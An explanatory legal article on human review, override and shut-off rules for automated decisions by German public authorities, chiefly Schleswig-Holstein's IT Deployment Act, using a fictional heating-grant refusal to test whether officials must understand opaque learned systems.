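# Human review and shut-off rules for automated decisions by public authorities, and whether they require systems that officials can understand

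## Automated decisions in public offices and what makes a system a black box

Public authorities use software to assess taxes, send out fee notices and sort applications. In some cases the software makes the decision itself, and no official looks at the individual case. Legislators in Germany and the European Union have responded with laws that provide human safeguards. Some of these laws let a person who receives a refusal demand human review, and require that officials be able to overrule a system and switch it off. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein passed such a law in 2022.

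An official reviewing an automated decision may see only the application and the result, such as a refusal, with no explanation of how the system reached it. Some argue that human review and shut-off rules are ineffective unless officials can understand how the system reached its result. Others argue that an official can decide the case afresh, regardless of what the system did, and some doubt that human review is the right safeguard.

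A fictional case helps distinguish these views. Every household with an annual income of 30,000 euros or less is entitled to a state heating grant. Ms Kramer applies and declares an income of 27,000 euros. The authority's system, which was trained on data to estimate incomes, puts hers at 32,400 euros and refuses the grant, partly because of a register entry that belongs to another person with the same name. Ms Kramer knows what she earns but has never heard of the entry. An official who sees only the system's result can tell that it is 5,400 euros higher than her figure, but not why.

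### The ruling and the room it leaves

The refusal is an administrative act, which in German law means a binding ruling by an authority in an individual case. The idea goes back to Otto Mayer, a pioneer of German administrative law, who in 1895 described such an act as an official pronouncement that determines what is to be lawful for the subject in the individual case. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, report a widespread view that Mayer's definition survives in the present statute. Unless it contains a gross and obvious error, the ruling takes effect when the authority notifies the person, and it stays in force until someone withdraws or annuls it or it expires. A refusal that rests on a stranger's register entry is therefore as binding as a correct one until someone withdraws or annuls it.

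The heating grant is a bound decision, meaning that once the facts are established, the law fixes the outcome and the authority has no discretion. If the statute provided instead that the authority *may* help households in hardship, an official would have to weigh Ms Kramer's circumstances, and two careful officials might lawfully reach different decisions. German legislators used roughly this distinction to limit full automation. The finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, reasoned in 2016 that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require an act of human will. On Ludwigs and Velling's reading, only bound decisions are eligible for full automation.

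A bound decision can still be hard to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, point to phrases such as "prevailing public interest", which can lead to a bound decision, open to full review by a court, and still be beyond what an algorithm can apply. Ms Kramer's case is difficult for a different reason. The rule simply compares two numbers, but her income, the fact it depends on, is uncertain, and the authority has left a learned system to determine it.

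### Who decides

An automated decision is one that a system produces without a human deciding the individual case. In decision support, the system proposes, scores or sorts, and an official formally decides. Ludwigs and Velling distinguish the two by who handles the facts. In a partly automated procedure, a caseworker typically establishes the facts and the machine applies the rule. In a fully automated one, the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts, as it did with Ms Kramer's income.

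Lawyers argued for decades over whether a machine could issue an administrative act, because the definition seemed to require a human will. Karl Zeidler raised the doubt in 1959. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that the authority exercises that will when it decides to hand the procedure over to the machine. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing, and it probably is as a reason for attributing the act to the authority. But the authority makes that decision without considering Ms Kramer's case, so if she asks for a review, the reviewer will be the first person to decide anything about her in particular.

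Full automation is still rare in Germany, but decision support is widespread. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name the broadcasting fee notice and motor vehicle registration as two of the few practical examples of full automation. For decision support, some state police forces use software to identify crime hotspots, and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used language samples since 2017 to determine where refugees come from. Austrian procedural law requires a human to approve every decision of an authority, according to a ministerial draft of March 2026. The draft would create a general legal basis for fully automated decisions.

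Some authorities automate only approvals. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the system at Norway's immigration directorate grants certain residence and citizenship applications and sends all others to a caseworker. Under such an arrangement, an official would have looked at Ms Kramer's application before any refusal went out.

Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and applicants at a higher level faced more scrutiny. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto objects that a system can violate fundamental rights without taking the final decision, and that legal definitions centred on fully automated decisions leave out most of what authorities do. Ruschemeier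 (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, similarly criticises a legal dichotomy that leaves out any decision in which a human takes part at some stage. An official who only signs a decision can thus take the case out of the protective rules.

One reason an official might do little more than sign is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information contradicts it. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes this bias in public bodies as overreliance on algorithmic advice despite "warning signals" from other sources. Ms Kramer's own declaration of 27,000 euros is one such signal.

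### Rules that people write and rules that a system learns

A programmer could write the rule for the heating grant as one line of code that pays the grant if annual income is at or below 30,000 euros. Anyone who can read the line can check it against the statute. Such a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities currently rely mainly on deterministic algorithms for their decisions, which keeps the steps traceable and the results predictable.

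To build a learned system, developers instead gather past cases in which they already know the answer, in this example households with known incomes, along with whatever other data they hold on each household. A training procedure has the model estimate the incomes, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. It repeats this many times. The result is a formula that no person wrote, which may have anywhere from a handful of weights to millions.

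Training of this kind reduces the total error across all households, so a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about Ms Kramer's income by several thousand euros, especially when one of its inputs describes somebody else. Also, her entitlement depends on her actual income, while 32,400 euros is an estimate of what households with her data tend to earn.

In 2023 Ludwigs and Velling wrote that German administration had not yet reached the stage of using self-learning algorithms. They warned that such systems can reach unexpected solutions and that their results are far harder to retrace afterwards than those of existing programs, which is why legal writers often speak of a "black box". Judging by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's description of current practice, Ms Kramer's authority is ahead of most real ones, at least where the system itself issues the refusal.

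Ludwigs and Velling's category covers both systems that learn from a set of training data and then stay fixed, and systems that keep adjusting as new cases come in. If Ms Kramer's authority uses the second kind, the model may have changed by the time an official opens her file, and entering the same data again might no longer yield 32,400 euros. The official could then reproduce the result under review only if the authority had kept a copy of the earlier version.

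A learned system can be easy to understand. A caseworker with a calculator could follow a learned formula with five weights. But a program that people wrote by hand over twenty years, with thousands of conditions that refer to one another, may be too complex for anyone in the office to understand.

### Three sources of opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs can be seen, but the person who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The same system can therefore be a black box to Ms Kramer and the caseworker but not to the company that built it. The standard explanation of why a person cannot follow a system comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity.

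Secrecy is the most familiar reason a system is a black box. Companies keep their algorithms secret to protect a competitive advantage, and authorities do so to stop people from gaming the system. German tax offices use a risk management system with confidential criteria to pick out unusual returns for manual checking. The public learned of the British visa tool only in 2020, and its full details are still unknown, although the Home Office stopped using it that August. Secrecy can prevent officials as well as citizens from seeing how a system works. If a private supplier treats the income model as a trade secret, the authority that signs the refusals may never have examined it.

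Burrell's next source of opacity is lack of expertise. Reading code and reading statistical models are separate specialist skills. A caseworker who knows the law on heating grants thoroughly may learn nothing from a system's source code, even if the supplier shares it willingly.

The model's complexity is a separate obstacle, because it remains even for a specialist with full access. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network, a model made of many small connected computing units, that recognises handwritten digits. A person would explain why a scrawl is an eight by describing its loops and strokes, but the network's units do not correspond to these or to anything else a person would pick out. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the scale and style of human reasoning. If the model behind Ms Kramer's refusal combines several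 hundred variables, the effect of the stray register entry may depend on many of the others, and there may be no short true sentence of the form "the entry added so many euros".

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. If a supplier's contract keeps the model secret, the authority needs a contract that discloses it. If caseworkers lack the training to understand the model, the authority needs to provide courses or access to a statistician. Neither remedy helps much if the model's own engineers cannot follow it. The authority can then choose a simpler model, use a technique that generates explanations after the fact, or design the review so that it does not depend on following the model. A system may well have all three problems at once, in which case ending the secrecy still leaves the other two.

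### Disclosure, interpretability and explanation

People usually say they want "transparency" from such systems, but the word covers at least three different things. One is disclosure, which means publishing or handing over information about a system, whether or not the recipient can understand it. If an authority sent Ms Kramer a file with every weight in the model, it would be disclosing a great deal, but she would learn almost nothing from it.

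Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system turns inputs into results in general, and it varies with the person. An explanation is an account of why a system gave its result in a particular case, for instance that a register entry raised the estimate.

Any of these can occur without the others. A one-line rule that a ministry keeps secret is still interpretable to anyone who sees it. Some methods generate an explanation for a single result of a model that nobody understands as a whole, though how faithful such explanations are is a separate technical question.

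An explanation differs from the legal grounds for a refusal. "Your income exceeds 30,000 euros" gives Ms Kramer the fact and the rule, and might look complete to a lawyer, but it does not explain where the figure of 32,400 came from. The sentence would read the same if a caseworker had misread a payslip. Some disclosures are also far more useful than others. Because the mistake in her case is in the input, a plain list of the records used in the estimate might let her spot the stranger's entry in a minute, and neither she nor the official would need to know anything about the model. Such a list would not reveal a mistake in the model's weights.

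### Four powers

Four powers recur in the laws on automated decisions, and they give people different things to do:

- To be told. The person learns that a system took or prepared the decision, and perhaps something about how it works. Without this, Ms Kramer has no particular reason to suspect a machine's estimate behind the refusal.
- To have a decision reviewed. A human being examines the single decision and can confirm, change or cancel it.
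- To override. An official replaces the system's result with another one, whether or not anybody has complained.
- To shut off. The authority takes the system out of operation and its staff do the task instead.

Review, override and shut-off are forms of human oversight, the general duty to have people who monitor a system and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the human. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Nobody was in the loop when the system refused Ms Kramer's grant.

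The powers also require different knowledge. In a review, Ms Kramer has already pointed out the problem, and because the decision is a bound one, proof of her income might settle it without any explanation of the model. To override a result unprompted, an official has to notice that her refusal is odd among many that look alike. For a shut-off, the authority has to know whether her case was a single accident or whether the system regularly mixes up people who share a name, which it cannot learn from her file.

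## What Schleswig-Holstein's law demands: review, override and shut-off

Schleswig-Holstein's IT-Einsatz-Gesetz (ITEG), roughly "IT Deployment Act", provides for all four powers. The state government introduced it in the state parliament (Landtag) in September 2021 as one article of a digitalisation bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2021). In the bill's explanatory memorandum, the government reported that the tax administration and the state office for social services were already running highly automated systems, some partly autonomous, although no general rule governed their use.

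The committee's recommendation to parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Bericht und Beschlussempfehlung* (2022), contains all thirteen sections of the ITEG and adds one word to the government's text. The CDU, Greens and FDP supported the bill in committee, while the SPD and the SSW, the party of the Danish minority, abstained. The law dates from 16 March 2022. According to a newer bill, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026), the Landtag amended the law in December 2023, so the current wording may differ in places from the 2022 text.

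### Which systems the law covers

The ITEG governs the public-law activity of the state, its municipalities and other public bodies in Schleswig-Holstein. Section 1 allows them to use "data-driven information technologies" and commits them to a list of principles, including the priority of human action, human oversight and transparency. The government intended these principles to settle doubts about how to read the other sections. Hesse's draft AI law, the Hessischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, opens with nearly the same wording.

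The law gives two different definitions of data-driven information technology. The definition in section 1 includes automated procedures that independently compare or interpret data to solve complex tasks, where earlier evaluations or reference data determine which data count and how much. Section 3 defines the term more narrowly, as an application that uses systems such as neural networks and machine learning and that further develops its decision-making parameters "without active intervention".

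A hand-coded rule, such as the one-line income test, probably falls outside both definitions. In the memorandum, the government contrasts data-driven systems with "traditional algorithms", which do not adapt to new data. German authorities still rely mainly on deterministic programs, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reported, so the ITEG does not cover most existing automated decisions. If a conventional program had got Ms Kramer's income wrong, she could not raise an AI objection.

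It is harder to say whether the law covers a learned model whose parameters no longer change. Suppose the supplier trained the income model once and then froze its weights. The model fits section 1 well, because reference data (the households with known incomes) determined its weights. Whether it fits section 3 depends on when the parameters have to "develop further".

One reading, which the bill's history gives some support, is that they must keep developing while the system is in use. An earlier, undated draft, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten*, aimed to permit technologies that "independently develop themselves further". The memorandum to the final bill still describes systems that adapt their output as the data grow, and gives the technology's changeable nature as the reason for regular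 checks.

On a broader reading, training itself counts as self-development, since nobody sets the weights by hand. The government dropped the reference to self-development from the bill's title. The government's examples also include a tool that works like a search engine and a system that checks eligibility for a benefit by following a prescribed chain of options, and neither needs to keep learning.

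The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. Under the narrower reading, an authority could escape every duty in the ITEG by freezing its model, and Ms Kramer's rights would depend on a maintenance setting she cannot see. But such an authority could reasonably argue from the wording of section 3 that the law does not cover its system. The rest of her case assumes that the law covers the system.

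### Prohibited uses

Section 2 permits data-driven technologies in general and then rules out four uses. Authorities may not use them to:

- exercise physical force against people
- process personal data in order to assess someone's personality, work performance, resilience or mental abilities, or to predict criminality
- identify people en masse by biometric features at assemblies or events
- issue an administrative act that involves discretion or a margin of assessment, meaning room for the authority's own judgement on whether a legal condition is met

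If an authority breaks one of these rules, it may not use any information it gained, and any resulting administrative act is void. A void act, unlike one that is merely unlawful, has no legal effect.

The heating grant is a bound decision, so section 2 does not prohibit automating it. The state's general administrative law, the Landesverwaltungsgesetz, also requires a legal provision that allows full automation. If the grant statute gave the authority discretion, the system could prepare the refusal but not issue it. The government notes in the memorandum that the ban covers only the "issuing" of an act. Officials may therefore use a system to establish the facts or to support a discretionary decision, as long as the decision results directly from an active exercise of human will.

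That condition is hard to check from outside, because an official who accepts a score after ten seconds leaves the same signature as one who weighs the file for an hour. The ban is strict as written, but it depends on the official's state of mind, which automation bias can weaken without anyone noticing.

### Three automation levels

The authority must assign every covered system to one of three automation levels and record the level in a separate declaration. The government derived the levels from SAE J3016, an industry standard for automated driving.

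- Level 1, assistance system: the system selects relevant information and ranks the factors that matter for the decision. An employee decides whether to use it, and whether to accept its result, reject it or run the task again with new parameters.
- Level 2, delegation: the system handles a particular task permanently, and no employee has to start the individual case. It can decide by itself in foreseeable situations and can improve its own method. Employees can help when a problem arises.
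- Level 3, autonomous decision: the system also solves problems by itself and can decide in situations that nobody foresaw.

Ms Kramer's system is at least at level 2, because it refuses applications without an official starting the case. It might be at level 3 if it resolves unexpected confusions, such as two people with the same name, without human help. Which level it is at makes little difference to her, because the AI objection covers both.

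The levels depend on how much the official does, regardless of how well anyone understands the system. A formula with five weights that issues refusals automatically is level 2, while a neural network with millions of weights is level 1 if an official accepts or rejects each of its scores. Section 9 requires more extensive controls at higher levels, so the neural network may be subject to lighter controls than the formula. The government reasoned that more automation makes a technology harder to control. That is plausible when a system decides thousands of cases a day, but it doesn't account for how opaque the system is.

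The ITEG also doesn't require anyone outside the authority to confirm the level. An authority can avoid AI objections by declaring level 1 instead of level 2, which gives it an incentive to describe a borderline system as mere assistance.

### When staff must take over

Section 5 protects the applicant while the case is still open. An employee must take over the task in any of four situations:

- The applicant points out weighty circumstances that speak against automated processing.
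- A report comes in of a problem with the processing.
- The system cannot process the task for technical reasons.
- The system keeps to its predefined parameters but does not deliver results that serve its purpose.

The committee added the word "weighty", which narrows the applicant's route. The government's example is an especially atypical case. Section 5 refers to all three levels, but the memorandum limits the takeover duty to levels 2 and 3. That limit makes some sense, because an employee is already handling the case at level 1.

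For all four situations, the authority must have a process that lets employees switch the system off and do its task instead. The takeover is compulsory, but the shut-off only has to be possible, and section 5 does not specify when someone must use it. The government adds that staff must be able to switch the system off at any time, and that their decision to do so overrides any operating state the system would otherwise keep. Section 11 allows the ministry responsible for IT to set binding rules for emergency, shut-off and reporting procedures.

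Section 5 might not have helped Ms Kramer. To point out special circumstances, she would have had to know that a system was going to estimate her income, but the duty to inform her individually applies only to the finished decision. The system ran without a technical fault, and it probably reported no problem, since a register entry under the right name looks valid.

An official could check the quality of the results by comparing the system's estimates with the proven incomes of a few hundred households. If the errors cluster among people with common names, the authority has a reason to stop using the system, and officials can discover this without following the model's calculations. Section 2 requires authorities to check regularly that they are using their systems lawfully, but it does not require this kind of comparison. The ITEG also sets no minimum number of staff who must be ready to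 take over the caseload after a shut-off.

Section 9 mentions a milder measure, reducing the degree of automation. The authority could move the income model from level 2 to level 1, so that officials decide each case with the estimate in front of them. Although this appears to increase human control, everyone affected would lose the AI objection, even if officials went on to approve nearly every estimate.

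### What the authority must disclose

Under section 6, the authority must disclose the algorithm and its underlying data. It may withhold them to protect personal data, a public interest in secrecy or the rights of third parties, which can include a supplier's trade secrets. If it withholds the algorithm, it must name its grounds. The authority must also describe, in generally understandable language, the algorithm's decision logic and how it basically works.

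Katharina Simbeck concluded in a 2022 analysis of the law that authorities need not disclose any training data. Section 6 supports this only in part. For a learned model, the underlying "data basis" most naturally means the training data, but the government asks for less than the raw data. According to the memorandum, the authority must state where the data come from, whether it collected them itself, which categories it uses, how it weights them and how current the data are. The authority may also withhold personal data, which make up almost all of a file of household incomes. Simbeck is therefore right that outsiders are unlikely to receive the training records, but an authority that disclosed nothing about them would need a ground for withholding that information.

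The government wanted this disclosure to let affected people check whether the underlying data was faulty. Ms Kramer would learn that the system draws on a particular register, which might make her suspicious, but a list of sources and categories would not show her the stranger's entry in her file.

Alongside the general disclosure, each decision must carry a notice that a data-driven system processed it wholly or partly. The notice has to contain:

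- disclosure of the algorithm used
- the extent of the system's use, with its automation level and an explanation of that level
- at levels 2 and 3, instructions on the AI objection and its consequences

In the memorandum, the government reduces the first item to much less. The notice must at least name the technology and should, where possible, say where the source code is public. On that reading, a line stating that a machine-learning model estimated the applicant's income would be enough. Ms Kramer would learn that the system exists, but she would get no explanation of her result.

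A written or electronic administrative act that comes from a system at level 2 or 3 is void if its notice is missing or incomplete. The government justified this rule by arguing that people could not otherwise tell that a machine was involved, and that society did not yet trust the technology. It excluded traffic signs and oral orders because giving instructions on an AI objection would be impractical there.

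The rule applies to grants as well as refusals. If the authority forgets to state the automation level, Ms Kramer's refusal is void and her application is still undecided. But her neighbour's approval, sent with the same omission, is also void, and the neighbour may already have spent the money. Because the penalty depends on which items the notice contains, an authority can avoid it with a complete form letter, even if its general description of the decision logic is useless.

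### Who is responsible and who can change the result

Section 4 makes the public body responsible for the system and its consequences, even when an outside company runs it. The contract must require the company to follow the ITEG. This gives the public body some leverage against secrecy, since it can insist on disclosure before it buys the system.

Section 7 permits data-driven technologies only under human oversight and requires the authority to name a contact person. The authority must also be able to attribute every decision that matters for the procedure to an employee at any time. However, it can attribute thousands of refusals to a caseworker who has never read them, so attribution alone does not ensure human review.

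The power to override lets responsible employees change any decision that rests on a data-driven system or that such a system substantially prepared. This includes decision support at level 1. The government stresses in the memorandum that no special conditions apply and that any employee responsible for the matter can use this power. An official may therefore replace the estimate of 32,400 euros with Ms Kramer's 27,000 without showing what the model did wrong, or even looking at how it works.

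But the official needs a reason to look at her file, and section 7 does not provide one. The government acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that oversight is possible only if humans can notice and assess deviations from normal operation. It also wanted to limit the use of one data-driven system as the only check on another.

### Ms Kramer's AI objection

Under Section 12 of the law, anyone who receives a decision based on a level 2 or 3 system can demand, within one month of notification, that a natural person review it and confirm, change or cancel it. For example, someone notified of a refusal on 4 May has until 4 June to demand a review.

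The applicant sends her AI objection to the authority that refused the grant. She does not have to explain what is wrong with the decision, because the objection only has to meet formal requirements. The authority charges no fee, but it does not reimburse her for postage or a lawyer.

She should send a letter. Section 12 requires writing, the formal electronic route under the Landesverwaltungsgesetz, or a statement that the authority writes down at its office. The memorandum suggests that an ordinary email will do, but an ordinary email does not normally satisfy the rules for formal electronic communication.

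Once a valid objection arrives, the law treats the refusal as not notified, without any ruling by the authority. An administrative act takes effect through notification, so the refusal no longer binds Ms Kramer, and she is again an applicant waiting for an answer. In its memorandum, the government goes further than the text of the law and writes that the act no longer exists, so a new procedure has to begin. The official therefore cannot simply confirm the old refusal, despite the wording at the start of section 12. Even if the outcome stays the same, Ms Kramer must receive a new act, which she can challenge by ordinary means.

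Only a natural person may issue the new act. It is unclear whether a data-driven system may help the official do so. The government reads section 12 as ruling out a new decision made "with the help of" AI. But when it explained the ban on automating discretionary acts, it read "issuing" as the final step only, so a system could still lawfully prepare the act. The stricter reading makes more sense here because the person affected has just asked for a human to judge the case.

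The official must also check any preparatory information that a data-driven system processed and on which the decision was based. In Ms Kramer's case, this is the figure of 32,400 euros. Section 12 does not specify how to check it, and there are two quite different ways to do so.

One is to set the figure aside and establish her income from other evidence. Payslips and a tax assessment showing 27,000 euros would get her the grant without any explanation of the model. But the stranger's entry would probably stay in her file, and the system could refuse her again next winter.

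The other is to find out where the figure came from. Section 8 helps somewhat, because it requires the authority to verify that the data it uses are valid and to document their source, supplier, context and collection date. With a list of the records behind the estimate, the official could find the entry and have it corrected. But documenting whole datasets would not necessarily produce such a list for an individual household, and section 8 does not expressly require one.

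The choice matters more where independent evidence is poor. If Ms Kramer were self-employed with irregular earnings and incomplete accounts, the official would have to weigh her declaration against the estimate. The official would need to know what the estimate is based on to give it any weight.

The government also hoped that AI objections would serve as random checks on whether a system works properly. They are a useful source of error reports, but they are not a random sample, because people who wrongly receive a grant or who believe the machine must be right have little reason to complain. Staff also learn little about the system from an objection unless somebody records how the new result differs from the old one and looks for the cause. Section 12 allows wider action, since the authority's process for shut-off and takeover also applies to objections, but it leaves staff to judge when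 one complaint justifies such action.

### Gaps in the AI objection

The largest gap is the exclusion of level 1, which means that the AI objection is available when no official looked at the case, but not when an official looked and deferred to the machine. If the same model displayed 32,400 euros to a caseworker who clicked "accept", Ms Kramer would receive the same refusal for the same wrong reason. She could not demand a human review under section 12, however, because in law a human would already have decided. She would still be entitled to notice that a system took part, although a missing notice would not make the refusal void.

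German law already offers an ordinary formal objection, the *Widerspruch*, against many administrative acts. She can file one without first filing an AI objection, but once she has filed it or any other formal remedy, an AI objection is inadmissible. If it is unclear which came first, the other remedy prevails. A cautious person who files an ordinary objection straight away therefore loses the right to a new decision that only a human may issue, though the authority must still deal with that objection.

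Starting with the AI objection is better for her if it is valid, because the refusal then counts as not notified and she can contest the new act later. If the objection is invalid, because she sent it by email or the system was only at level 1, the refusal stands and the time for an ordinary objection keeps running. That period is usually also one month, so she may learn of the mistake too late. The government's position is that disputes about validity can be settled by asking a court for a declaration, but that is a heavy burden for someone seeking a heating grant.

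Objecting is also risky when the decision is partly favourable. Suppose the system had awarded Ms Kramer 300 euros when she expected 600. Her AI objection would make the whole act count as not notified, including the award of 300 euros, and she would have no binding award until an official issued a new act. Section 12 makes no exception for the part she is content with, sets no deadline for the new decision and does not forbid a worse one. A lawyer could argue that she may limit her objection to the missing half, as people generally can with an ordinary objection, but nothing in the section's wording supports that argument.

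Only the person to whom the authority addressed the decision can raise the objection, so a neighbour harmed by somebody else's building permit cannot use it. The authority that made the decision also carries out the review. The ITEG does not require the reviewer to come from another unit or to have special training in the system, although section 9 lists staff training among the controls that authorities have to consider.

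### Which duties need an interpretable system

In the general part of the bill, the government wrote that administrative action must be transparent to remain reviewable. This is close to the claim that review is meaningless without understanding. However, officials can perform many of the individual duties on a system that nobody understands.

| Duty | Section | Does someone have to understand how the system reaches its results? |
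|---|---|---|
| Keep discretionary acts in human hands | 2 | No. What counts is who decides. |
| Take over a task, or switch the system off | 5 | No. Recognising poor results takes evidence about outcomes. |
| Describe the decision logic in plain language | 6 | Yes, at least in outline. |
| Attach a notice to each decision | 6 | No. Naming the technology and its level appears to suffice. |
| Change a result | 7 | No. Responsibility for the case is enough. |
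| Use valid data and document their source | 8 | No, though the records help to trace errors. |
| Provide methods for checking and tracing decision processes | 9 | Yes, to a degree that the law leaves open. |
| Decide again after an AI objection | 12 | Not if independent evidence settles the facts. Otherwise, often yes. |

The plain-language description is the clearest case, because somebody has to understand the decision logic before describing it to the public. This is easy for a formula with five weights, and disclosing the weighting, as the government wants authorities to do, would reveal nearly the whole model. A model with several hundred interacting variables has no single weight for "register data". The authority could still write truthfully that the model estimates income from tax, housing and register data, but it is doubtful that this describes its "decision logic".

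Section 6 does not list complexity as a ground for withholding information. On a strict reading, an authority that cannot describe its model's logic should not use the model. But the description is required only alongside the disclosure, so if trade secrets block the disclosure altogether, a supplier might argue that the description is not required either. That would be an odd result, because the clause is meant for lay readers, who could follow a general description without learning any secrets.

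Section 9 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the individual case. It includes methods for checking decision processes and for their *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, which means that a person can follow them afterwards, but it does not specify who that person must be. If it is enough that the supplier's engineer can follow the process, a log of inputs, outputs and model versions together with the right software might meet the requirement. If the caseworker who reviews Ms Kramer's refusal must be able to follow it, the authority needs either a much simpler model or a reliable method of explanation.

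The memorandum suggests a flexible standard, because the government describes the measures in section 9 as a help for those who choose the controls and expects authorities to adapt them where necessary. But section 2 imposes a firm duty to ensure that a system is transparent and controllable. The ITEG therefore seems to require some interpretability, mainly for supervising and describing the system, but an official's power to act in a single case does not seem to depend on it.

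Section 10 contains a related safeguard for models that change. After an unwanted or unauthorised alteration, the authority must be able to return to a version that works as intended or use additional parameters to restore the intended operation. If it keeps old versions for this purpose, an official could also use them to reproduce Ms Kramer's result. But the section is about security and does not require the authority to keep the exact version behind each decision.

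### The 2026 bill and the missing record

In March 2026 the state government proposed renaming the ITEG the Künstliche-Intelligenz-Einsatz-Gesetz (KIEG), or "Artificial Intelligence Deployment Act". The bill, Drucksache 20/4202, would also state that the law supplements the EU's AI Act. The government believes the AI Act applies only as far as the EU has the power to legislate, so the state still needs its own rules on administrative procedure and organisation. The bill would not change the levels, the takeover duty, the notice, the override or the AI objection.

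The bill also leaves the definition in section 3 unchanged. The new title includes "artificial intelligence systems" alongside data-driven technologies, which supports the view that the law covers models with fixed weights, but an authority could still rely on the definition's old wording to argue otherwise. A separate article of the bill would apply the ITEG's principles, including the priority of human action, to the state's new e-government law. Those principles would then also apply to conventional software, but the AI objection would not.

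The government justified the new name by saying that the old title had left the law's rules unknown to many people, which it called problematic as authorities make more use of AI. If officials were among those people, the consequences could be serious. An authority that ran a system at level 2 without knowing the ITEG would probably have left out the required notice, which would make all its written decisions from that system void.

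The Landtag referred the bill to its economic and digital affairs committee on 19 March (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2026). D64, a digital policy association, was still submitting recommendations for the legislative process on 2 July (D64, 2026). Later coverage concentrated on another part of the bill, a digital account for dealing with public offices. n-tv's *Digitales Bürgerkonto ab 2028* (2026) reported on 23 September that the account was to become mandatory in 2028 and that welfare associations had questions about its ease of use. It is unclear whether the Landtag has passed the bill.

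There is just as little evidence of how the existing law has worked. Section 13 requires the government to evaluate the ITEG with scientific support and report to the Landtag within four years of the law's entry into force, which put the deadline in 2026. In the 2021 memorandum, the government expected the evaluation to show how far authorities had implemented the law and where it needed changes. When the government gave its reasons in March 2026 for amending the ITEG, it mentioned neither an evaluation nor how many AI objections had been made. It is unclear whether the report has since reached the Landtag or how many people have used the objection. The ITEG does not itself require authorities to count objections, so the evaluators may have to ask each authority how many it has received and how many led to a different result.

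## Other German rules: state laws, federal procedure and the Constitutional Court

Schleswig-Holstein's ITEG supplements older, more general rules of administrative procedure. Three federal provisions have governed fully automated decisions since January 2017. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) is the general rule, while section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung, AO) covers tax and section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) covers social benefits. The states have their own procedural acts, and those of Hesse and Baden-Württemberg also contain a section 35a.

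### When federal law sends a case to an official

Section 35a VwVfG allows a fully automated administrative act if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Both conditions concern the type of decision, so lawyers can check them in advance, but they don't identify individual cases that need human review. Section 24 partly addresses this by requiring an authority that issues acts automatically to take account of relevant facts provided by the person that the automatic procedure would not have established.

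In tax and social law, whether a decision may be fully automated depends on the individual case. A tax office may assess a tax entirely by machine as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and section 31a SGB X sets nearly the same condition for benefits. The Fiscal Code requires the tax return to include a field for anything that, in the taxpayer's view, calls for an official. An entry there counts as a reason for an official to handle that part of the case, which then can't be fully automated. The taxpayer doesn't have to show "weighty" circumstances, as an applicant in Schleswig-Holstein does, or know how the software works. But the field only helps people who realise that their case is unusual, and Ms Kramer had no reason to think hers was.

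Tax offices also have to look for errors that no taxpayer has pointed out. Section 88(5) AO permits their risk management systems, which select returns for manual checking, on four conditions:

- Officials fully check a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns.
- Officials check the returns that the system flags.
- Officials can pick out other returns for a full check themselves.
- The tax authorities regularly review whether the system is meeting its goals.

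The random sample is the most useful of these for finding hidden errors. Unlike objections to automated decisions, it covers cases where nobody has complained, including returns that the system rated as harmless. Officials can learn from it without understanding the system. The same section prohibits publishing details of the system where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

If the heating grant were a social benefit, section 31a would apply to Ms Kramer. Her declaration of 27,000 euros contradicts the system's estimate, which is arguably a reason for an official to handle the case. But the system would pass it to an official only if someone had programmed it to stop when the two figures differ. If it were programmed to use its own estimate instead, it would issue the refusal, and no one would examine whether that was lawful unless she challenged it.

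Federal law has a weaker duty to give reasons when a machine issues the decision. Section 39 VwVfG normally requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds of a written act, but it exempts acts issued with automatic equipment if the circumstances don't call for reasons. The Fiscal Code and the Social Code contain similar exemptions, although a benefit claimant can still demand reasons within a year. The exemption makes sense for a fee notice that shows its calculation, but it is much harder to justify for a refusal based on an estimated income.

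None of the three provisions requires authorities to tell people that a machine decided, offer a special human review or have a shut-off procedure. Someone who disagrees with a decision has to use the ordinary remedies. Officials can correct mistakes under their general powers to withdraw or change decisions, and social law sometimes requires them to. Under section 44 SGB X, for example, an authority that wrongly refused a benefit must withdraw the refusal even after the deadline for challenging it has passed.

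### Permission to automate in Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg

Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed the state's 2025 draft law on 4 February 2026, and it took effect after publication on 27 February (Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze*, 2026). A new section 17a of the state's E-Government Act lets authorities try out fully automated administrative acts, including acts issued with AI, within the limits of the state's section 35a. They still may not automate decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

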